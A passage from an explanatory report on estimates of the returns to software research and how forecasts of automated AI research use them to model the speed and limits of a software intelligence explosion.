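| Specialists, plus 1% of each outsider's work | 150 | 3,568 | 24-fold | 1.1 |
| Specialists, plus 10% of each outsider's work | 1,045 | 6,880 | 6.6-fold | 1.8 |
| The whole community equally | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4-fold | 2.5 |

The right row depends on how much the specialists draw on ideas from outside, which no publication database records. Erdil and colleagues would ideally choose the count that makes the Jones law fit best, but they consider this far too optimistic for most fields, where the data are too sparse to show which count fits best.

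The problem is worst for deep learning, which was small when the records began. The count for computer vision is closer to the first row than to the last, so r is more likely to be too low than too high. In an old field such as linear programming, specialists have been a stable part of the community for decades, so the two counts probably grow at similar rates.

### Less able newcomers

Counts of authors or staff give newcomers the same weight as the people already there. If a growing field has to recruit people who are less suited to research, effort grows more slowly than the count, and the estimate of r is too low.

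In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated the size of this effect for the US economy, using earnings to infer ability. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while people who moved into research earned nearly 20% more than the colleagues they left behind. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the people who switch are those who find the two careers about equally attractive, so the lower pay of those who left research implies that a researcher on the margin is less able than the average one.

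Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because college became less selective. Their estimate is based partly on the growing spread of graduates' earnings and the expansion of college education. Graduates made up about 10% of the workforce in 1960 and 37% in 2017.

Correcting for the decline raises predicted long-run economic growth by a factor of 1.85. Long-run growth in the model is r times the growth of the labour force, so r rises by the same factor. If that factor also applied to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32, r for the US economy would be about 0.6, still well below one.

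Newer evidence also suggests that researchers have become less able on average. In a July 2026 appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations for a year's patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Scientists and engineers in a survey begun in 1997 also scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a survey begun in 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall. Ekerdt and Wu caution that inventors may now have more to learn before they can contribute, in which case part of the decline in citations reflects harder problems rather than less able people.

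Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI researchers. Their numbers have grown much faster than those of all US researchers, which could have lowered their average ability faster. But AI has become better paid and more prestigious, so it may attract abler people than it used to. In the estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI, staff have a weight of only one third and research compute has the rest. If the productivity of the average employee had fallen by 14% a year, the growth of total effort would be 1.10 a year instead of 1.15, and the estimate would rise to one.

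The correction matters for forecasts because a company running a million copies of its best AI system would not have to accept worse researchers as it added more. Ekerdt and Wu call the part of diminishing returns that comes from declining researcher quality transitional even for people, since it ends when the share of the workforce in research stops rising.

### The wrong kind of efficiency

The threshold of one applies to how much research a given stock of chips can do, which depends on how much computing power AI systems need to run. The estimates for computer vision and language models are instead based on the computing power needed for training, which a company does once per model, and those for reinforcement learning are based on how much practice a system needs.

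Cunningham and colleagues show what has to happen between a gain in training efficiency and a gain in research. In their model, progress accelerates if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score if it helps as much as doubling training compute. If r is one, progress would accelerate only if each additional point increased research effort by at least 15%.

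Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI raises engineers' productivity by 9% for each point that models gain. The estimate comes from Anthropic's engineers, who reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the gain. Even at 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48%, so r would have to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

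That figure describes companies in which people still do much of the work. The threshold could be lower after full automation, because a better model improves the work of every copy. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates in which one extra point is worth roughly as much as running 15–30% more AI systems. If AI labour were the only input to research, doubling training efficiency would multiply research effort by two to four, and the threshold for r would be between one half and one. If AI labour had a weight of only one third, because experiments also need computing power, the threshold would be between about 1.5 and 3.

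These thresholds are very uncertain. The value of an extra point comes from two separate studies, which used different tasks and earlier generations of models. The published central estimates for AI fields, between 1.2 and 1.9, lie well within the range of possible thresholds, so an r of 1.4 for training image classifiers could be enough for acceleration or far too little.

Counts of computing operations also miss some improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of Flash Attention, which saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful but does not reduce the computation needed for the first stage of its training. Leaving out such gains makes the estimate of r too low. Reasoning models cause an error in the opposite direction. They do better on tests but take more computation to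 run, so some of their apparent gain in efficiency disappears when they work as researchers.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The Transformer saves a larger proportion of computing in larger training runs, so no single efficiency figure holds at every scale. The 2026 revision of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 for a training run of about 10^22 operations, but the gain may have been only about 20-fold for a run of 10^16 operations. Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, so software for small runs may have improved more slowly than hardware. Dividing these rates by the growth in the number of language papers gives an r of about 1.3 for the large run and 0.5 for the small one.

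The result also depends on which older algorithm one uses as the baseline. Suppose someone trains a series of Transformers with the same design, each with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, which Transformers replaced, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it does not grow at all relative to a standard Transformer. With the same count of papers, r would be 0.8 using the LSTM baseline and zero using the Transformer baseline, although nobody has improved the algorithm.

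Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. When the improvements were tested one at a time in small models, their gains multiplied to 21.7-fold over the LSTM, but together they achieved only a 7.9-fold gain. An estimate of r based on the larger figure would be about 50% too high.

The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead found that newer algorithms get only negligibly more out of each increase in model size or data than older ones do. A statistical model that allowed only this kind of algorithmic progress predicted results about as well as one that allowed none.

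The experiments are better evidence that dependence on scale exists than of its size. In historical data, newer models usually had more computing as well, so the two influences are hard to separate. The experiments compare old and new designs directly. However, the models had at most 29 million parameters, and few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might fall behind more slowly. The researchers did check that the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain if the Transformer's measured advantage in scaling were 25% larger or smaller.

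For a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, this error makes r too high, because gains that depend on ever larger runs would stop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the error might be smaller than it looks, because researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale as a result of expecting computing power to keep growing and having little reason to look for others. If hardware stopped growing, they would look for improvements that work at their existing scale, but we can't tell from the historical record how many they would find.

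### Fields that happen to have records

Estimates of r exist only where somebody has recorded both progress and effort. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and his co-authors, who considered many cases but could use only a few for this reason. Bloom's team left out artificial light, although its price has a long record, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs contributed to the fall in price, and the team did not know how to count all the research involved.

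People are more likely to organize contests and write histories of progress in fields that are progressing, so this selection may favour fields with a high r. Suppose that r has a median of 0.8 across all kinds of software, with about two thirds of fields within a factor of two of it. If researchers measured only the half with the highest r, the median of their estimates would be about 1.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the actual bias. It could be large, since nearly half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's broader collection had improved little or not at all.

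This bias matters most when forecasters use chess engines or SAT solvers as a guide to AI. It matters less for estimates from AI itself, because AI is the field they want to know about. But many forecasters became interested in language models only after the models had begun to improve quickly, so progress in the period they study may have been unusually fast.

Records can also begin too late, because researchers can measure a drop in the computing a task needs only after some program has managed to do it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet at image classification had fallen 44-fold since AlexNet. Earlier methods would have needed an enormous amount of computing to match it, if they could have done so at all. The 44-fold figure leaves out the work that made AlexNet's accuracy possible, so they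 say it may strongly understate progress. This omission makes estimates of r too low.

### Which errors could move an estimate across one

The central estimates for chess (0.82), OpenAI (0.96) and linear programming (1.08) are so close to one that a modest error could put them on the wrong side of it. The estimate for SAT solvers (3.5) would be on the wrong side only if the error were much larger.

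| Error | Fields most affected | Likely effect on r | Could it move an estimate across one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort follows progress | All | Too high or too low | Yes. For chess, a λ about a fifth higher would be enough. |
| Count of effort too narrow | Computer vision, language models | Too low | Yes, if the estimate is below one, as it is for computer vision with a 16-month doubling time. |
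| Less able newcomers | Fields that count authors or staff | Too low | Yes for OpenAI, but probably not for the US economy. |
| Wrong kind of efficiency | Computer vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Unclear, because the threshold itself moves | Yes. The relevant threshold could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3. |
| Gains that depend on scale | Language models | Too high | Yes. The estimate is about 1.3 for large runs and 0.5 for small ones. |
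| Selection of fast-moving fields | Chess, SAT solvers and linear programming, when used as a guide to AI | Too high | Yes for software in general, but it does not change the r of any one field. |
| Records that begin late | Computer vision | Too low | Yes, if the estimate is below one, but the size is unknown. |

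## How forecasts of automated AI research use the estimates

Forecasters of AI progress mostly work from the same few estimates: about 0.83 for chess and 1.4 for computer vision from Erdil and colleagues, and 1.2 to 1.9 for three AI fields from Ho and Whitfill. Some forecasters find no strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion, while others calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within a year and a half. Most of the disagreement comes from choices that are not settled by the data, such as which field's estimate to rely on and how much to subtract from it because hardware stays fixed.

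### From 1.4 for computer vision to a range of 0.5 to 2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for a high r in the Forethought report that also contains the estimate for algorithms in general. They start from computer vision and then adjust the estimate three times:

| Step | Resulting r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Data on training efficiency and authors |
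| Other improvements that multiply with better training | Up to twice as high | Judgement |
| New capabilities | Perhaps twice as high again | Judgement |
| Both adjustments together | About 1 to 4 | Judgement |
| Fixed hardware | About 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |

The computer vision estimate covers only gains in training efficiency. Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example by giving them tools, and find ways to make them produce text faster. These gains multiply those from more efficient training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such technique often improved performance on particular tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, but they have no yearly rate for these gains. For r to double, the extra gains would have to match the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in computer vision, while total research effort grew no faster than the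 number of vision authors.

The estimates are adjusted for new capabilities because a model that can do something new may help researchers more than a cheaper copy of an old one. Eth and Davidson note that developers were generally more excited by advances like GPT-4, which could do more than GPT-3.5, than by cheaper versions of existing models. They count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as a doubling of efficiency would. The contribution to research output is the right quantity for modeling the feedback loop, but nobody has measured it.

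Applying both factors in full would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4, and point out that this would make the returns to software research similar to those for hardware. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though these figures may be somewhat too high.

Eth and Davidson then halve the range because a software intelligence explosion would take place on fixed hardware. Researchers would have less computing power for experiments than if hardware kept growing. They would also lose a source of easy ideas, since each increase in computing power has let them look for algorithms that work at a new scale. Eth and Davidson do not lower r further, because AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less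 than a thousandth of its compute. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divides r by three, would give a range of about 0.3 to 1.3.

A range of 0.5 to 2 is centred proportionally on the threshold of 1, since it runs from half the threshold to twice it. Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", but add that we can't be confident either way.

They also show that progress could be fast for a while even with a low r. Suppose λ is one and software doubles in the first month after full automation. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

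### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a range for r to forecast the size of an explosion. They simulate a company where AI systems have replaced every human researcher and computing power stays fixed. Their values for r are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives a probability of about 60% that r starts above one.

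The median already includes a correction for fixed hardware. It corresponds to a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a weight of one half on research labour:

r = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25 = 1.2

OpenAI's spending suggests a weight of about one third on labour. This would lower the median to 0.8 and the probability of starting above one to about 40%.

Full automation also immediately speeds up progress, because it gives the company far more researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that software progress would then be between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

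The simulations give a probability of about 60% that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and about 20% that it makes more than ten. The probabilities are about 40% and 10% for the same amounts of progress within four months. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when software and computing power were both improving. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so making three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvements.

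A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected on the forum LessWrong that half the inputs to the estimated speed-up from automation were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that a formal model could make such guesses look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden themselves have little confidence in the specific numbers.

### More weight on chess

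In a 2024 essay, Epoch AI draws a more cautious conclusion from the same estimates. The median estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming are above one, but Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate, which is just below one. It considers an r above one for software very plausible but finds no strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

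If we take the published errors at face value, the probability that r is above one is about 12% for chess and 85% for computer vision. Someone who trusted the two fields equally as guides to AI would put the probability for AI at about 50%, and someone who gave chess two thirds of the weight would put it at just over a third. Either weighting is reasonable, because the chess data are better but computer vision is much closer to the research AI companies do.

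Epoch AI's other reason for caution is that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. Faster computers may have allowed researchers to explore more complex algorithms. If so, software would improve more slowly without faster hardware. Epoch AI is more confident that progress would accelerate if AI systems automated research while computing power also grew.

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE*, uses the chess data differently. Its research input is money, so it needs to know how much faster software improves when companies spend more. It assumes that 1% more spending adds only 0.35% to research labour, and multiplies this by the λ of 0.4 from chess:

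λ for spending = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14

*GATE* gives research spending an exponent of 0.14, so doubling spending speeds up progress by only 10%. With its β of 0.32, the long-run returns to spending are 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. This is consistent with its r of 1.25, which measures the returns to labour. In the feedback loop, more efficient software supplies labour directly, without extra spending, so r is the figure to compare with the threshold of one. A forecaster who used the 0.44 instead would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

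### A tenfold faster pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They average the central values for the three AI fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

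The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows research down. It leaves out the immediate jump in pace that Davidson and Houlden include, so the projected pace could also be too slow.

The result depends heavily on the high λ, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. If λ were 0.4, as in chess, and β were lower in proportion, r would still be about 1.4, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last. Reaching a tenfold faster pace would then take about four and a half years. Software would also have to become about a billion times as efficient, compared with only a few hundred times under Chan and colleagues' values. Software may reach its limits well before a billionfold improvement.

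### How r can start above one and then fall

Hardware limits what software can achieve. No amount of research can make a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert, for example. At that limit, further research effort brings no improvement and r is zero. An r that starts above one must therefore fall below one at some point, and an explosion would slow down from then on.

Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first AI systems that can automate AI research. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and are probably far from the most intelligent possible. The first AI systems that can automate AI research will probably also need much more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become far more efficient. They add that the sooner AI systems automate research,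 the more room for improvement will be left, and the more likely r is to still be above one.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. They put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. With an r of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls to one after about one sixth of the distance, when software has improved roughly 70-fold. Because r is never far above one, the pace of progress peaks only about 12% above its level just after automation, and nearly all the extra speed in this central case comes from the immediate eightfold jump. The starting value of r matters much more at the top of the range, where an r of 3.6 would stay above one for almost eight orders of magnitude.

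*GATE* has a much lower ceiling. Its table of parameters sets the default at 10,000 times the software efficiency of 2025, but its text says 100,000 times, and the range is from 50 to 100 million times. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. With a ceiling of 10,000, growth is therefore half as fast as it would otherwise be once efficiency has risen 100-fold.

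Such a ceiling can prevent acceleration from the start. Suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32. Without a ceiling, r is 1.25. With a ceiling of 10,000, the shrinking room for improvement has the same effect as adding 0.11 to β, so the effective r starts at 0.93 and keeps falling. With a ceiling of 100,000, it starts at 0.98. With a ceiling of 100 million, progress speeds up until software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start.

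No forecaster has good evidence for how far AI algorithms can improve before they reach a limit. *GATE* sets its default limit mainly by extrapolating from the four orders of magnitude that AI algorithms have gained since 2014. A comparison with the human brain in the same paper suggests a limit of 12 orders of magnitude instead.

The slowdown could also come from one part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use a chip at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Rapid progress on one such part can cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining parts account for nearly all the compute used. The r for the whole system then falls, even if other parts could still improve a lot.

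### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

An r below one would not rule out accelerating AI progress if hardware could grow too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software can speed up chip research, for instance, and better chips provide more computing power for software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so no single sector needs an r above one on its own.

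In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations reach infinity. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this result if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

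Cunningham and colleagues apply this approach to a model of AI companies. They add the strength of the economic loops to that of the software loop, and growth accelerates if the total is above one. On their rough figures, the software loop's strength is about 0.6. If each extra point on their capability index raised the money available for training compute by about 6%, the total would reach one, even without counting the money for data and experiments.

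These loops are slower than the software loop because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres. With a software r of 0.8, progress could therefore slow for a few years and then accelerate as new hardware arrives.

### Limits on parallel work

An r above one might also not be enough. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that forecasters have overlooked limits on how much research a field can usefully do at once. The Jones law allows unlimited progress in ten minutes if enough researchers work in parallel. In reality, researchers need time to find, make and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. Training runs and experiments also contain long chains of calculations that more chips cannot shorten.

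Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit. If the limit rises as quickly as the supply of AI researchers, the usual threshold of one still applies. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still explodes but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation can speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

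The threshold for acceleration rises if the Jones law is changed so that usable effort grows only in proportion to A^x, with x below one. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λx − β), so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/x. If x is 0.8, r must be above 1.25, and if x is 0.5, it must be above 2. Most of the published estimates for AI fields would then be too low for acceleration.

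Nobody has measured how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers forecasts of its timing incomplete unless they account for how quickly the limit rises.

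The time each generation of improvement takes also matters. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI capability cannot reach infinity in finite time unless this time shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months, and successive generations improved software 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, software would be about 33,000 times better after a year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the total is still finite. Ord expects such growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generations.

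Training runs currently make up a large part of the generation time, and the longest take three months or more. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a two-month run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

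*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit on acceleration. In its model of several organizations, if companies benefit from each other's improvements, the whole field can accelerate even though no company would do so alone. One company's data may therefore not be enough to judge the danger.

### Measuring the gain from each new model

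Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold that forecasters can apply to each new model: a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The current figure appears to be lower, at roughly 9% per point, based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

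The 15% threshold holds if r is one. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would lower the threshold to about 8%, just below the current figure, but that estimate does not account for the growth of research compute. An r of 0.8 would raise the threshold to 19%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. A single survey cannot show whether this has happened. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration currently, but do not rule it out in the near future.

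The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also focuses on how much better AI becomes at research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) contrasts the group's model with older ones such as GATE, which calculate research inputs from the share of tasks that AI can automate and the available computing power. In the group's model, research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting them. Software efficiency then follows the Jones law, in which β measures diminishing returns.

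Better taste alone can cause acceleration in this model if

m > β

where m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). Research effort has an exponent of one, so r is 1/β and the condition is the same as r > 1/m. If a doubling of effective compute brought only half a doubling of taste, r would have to be above 2.

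This condition holds in 38% of simulations that use the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. Many of the others still reach superhuman AI quickly, because AI can speed up research a great deal before diminishing returns slow it down.
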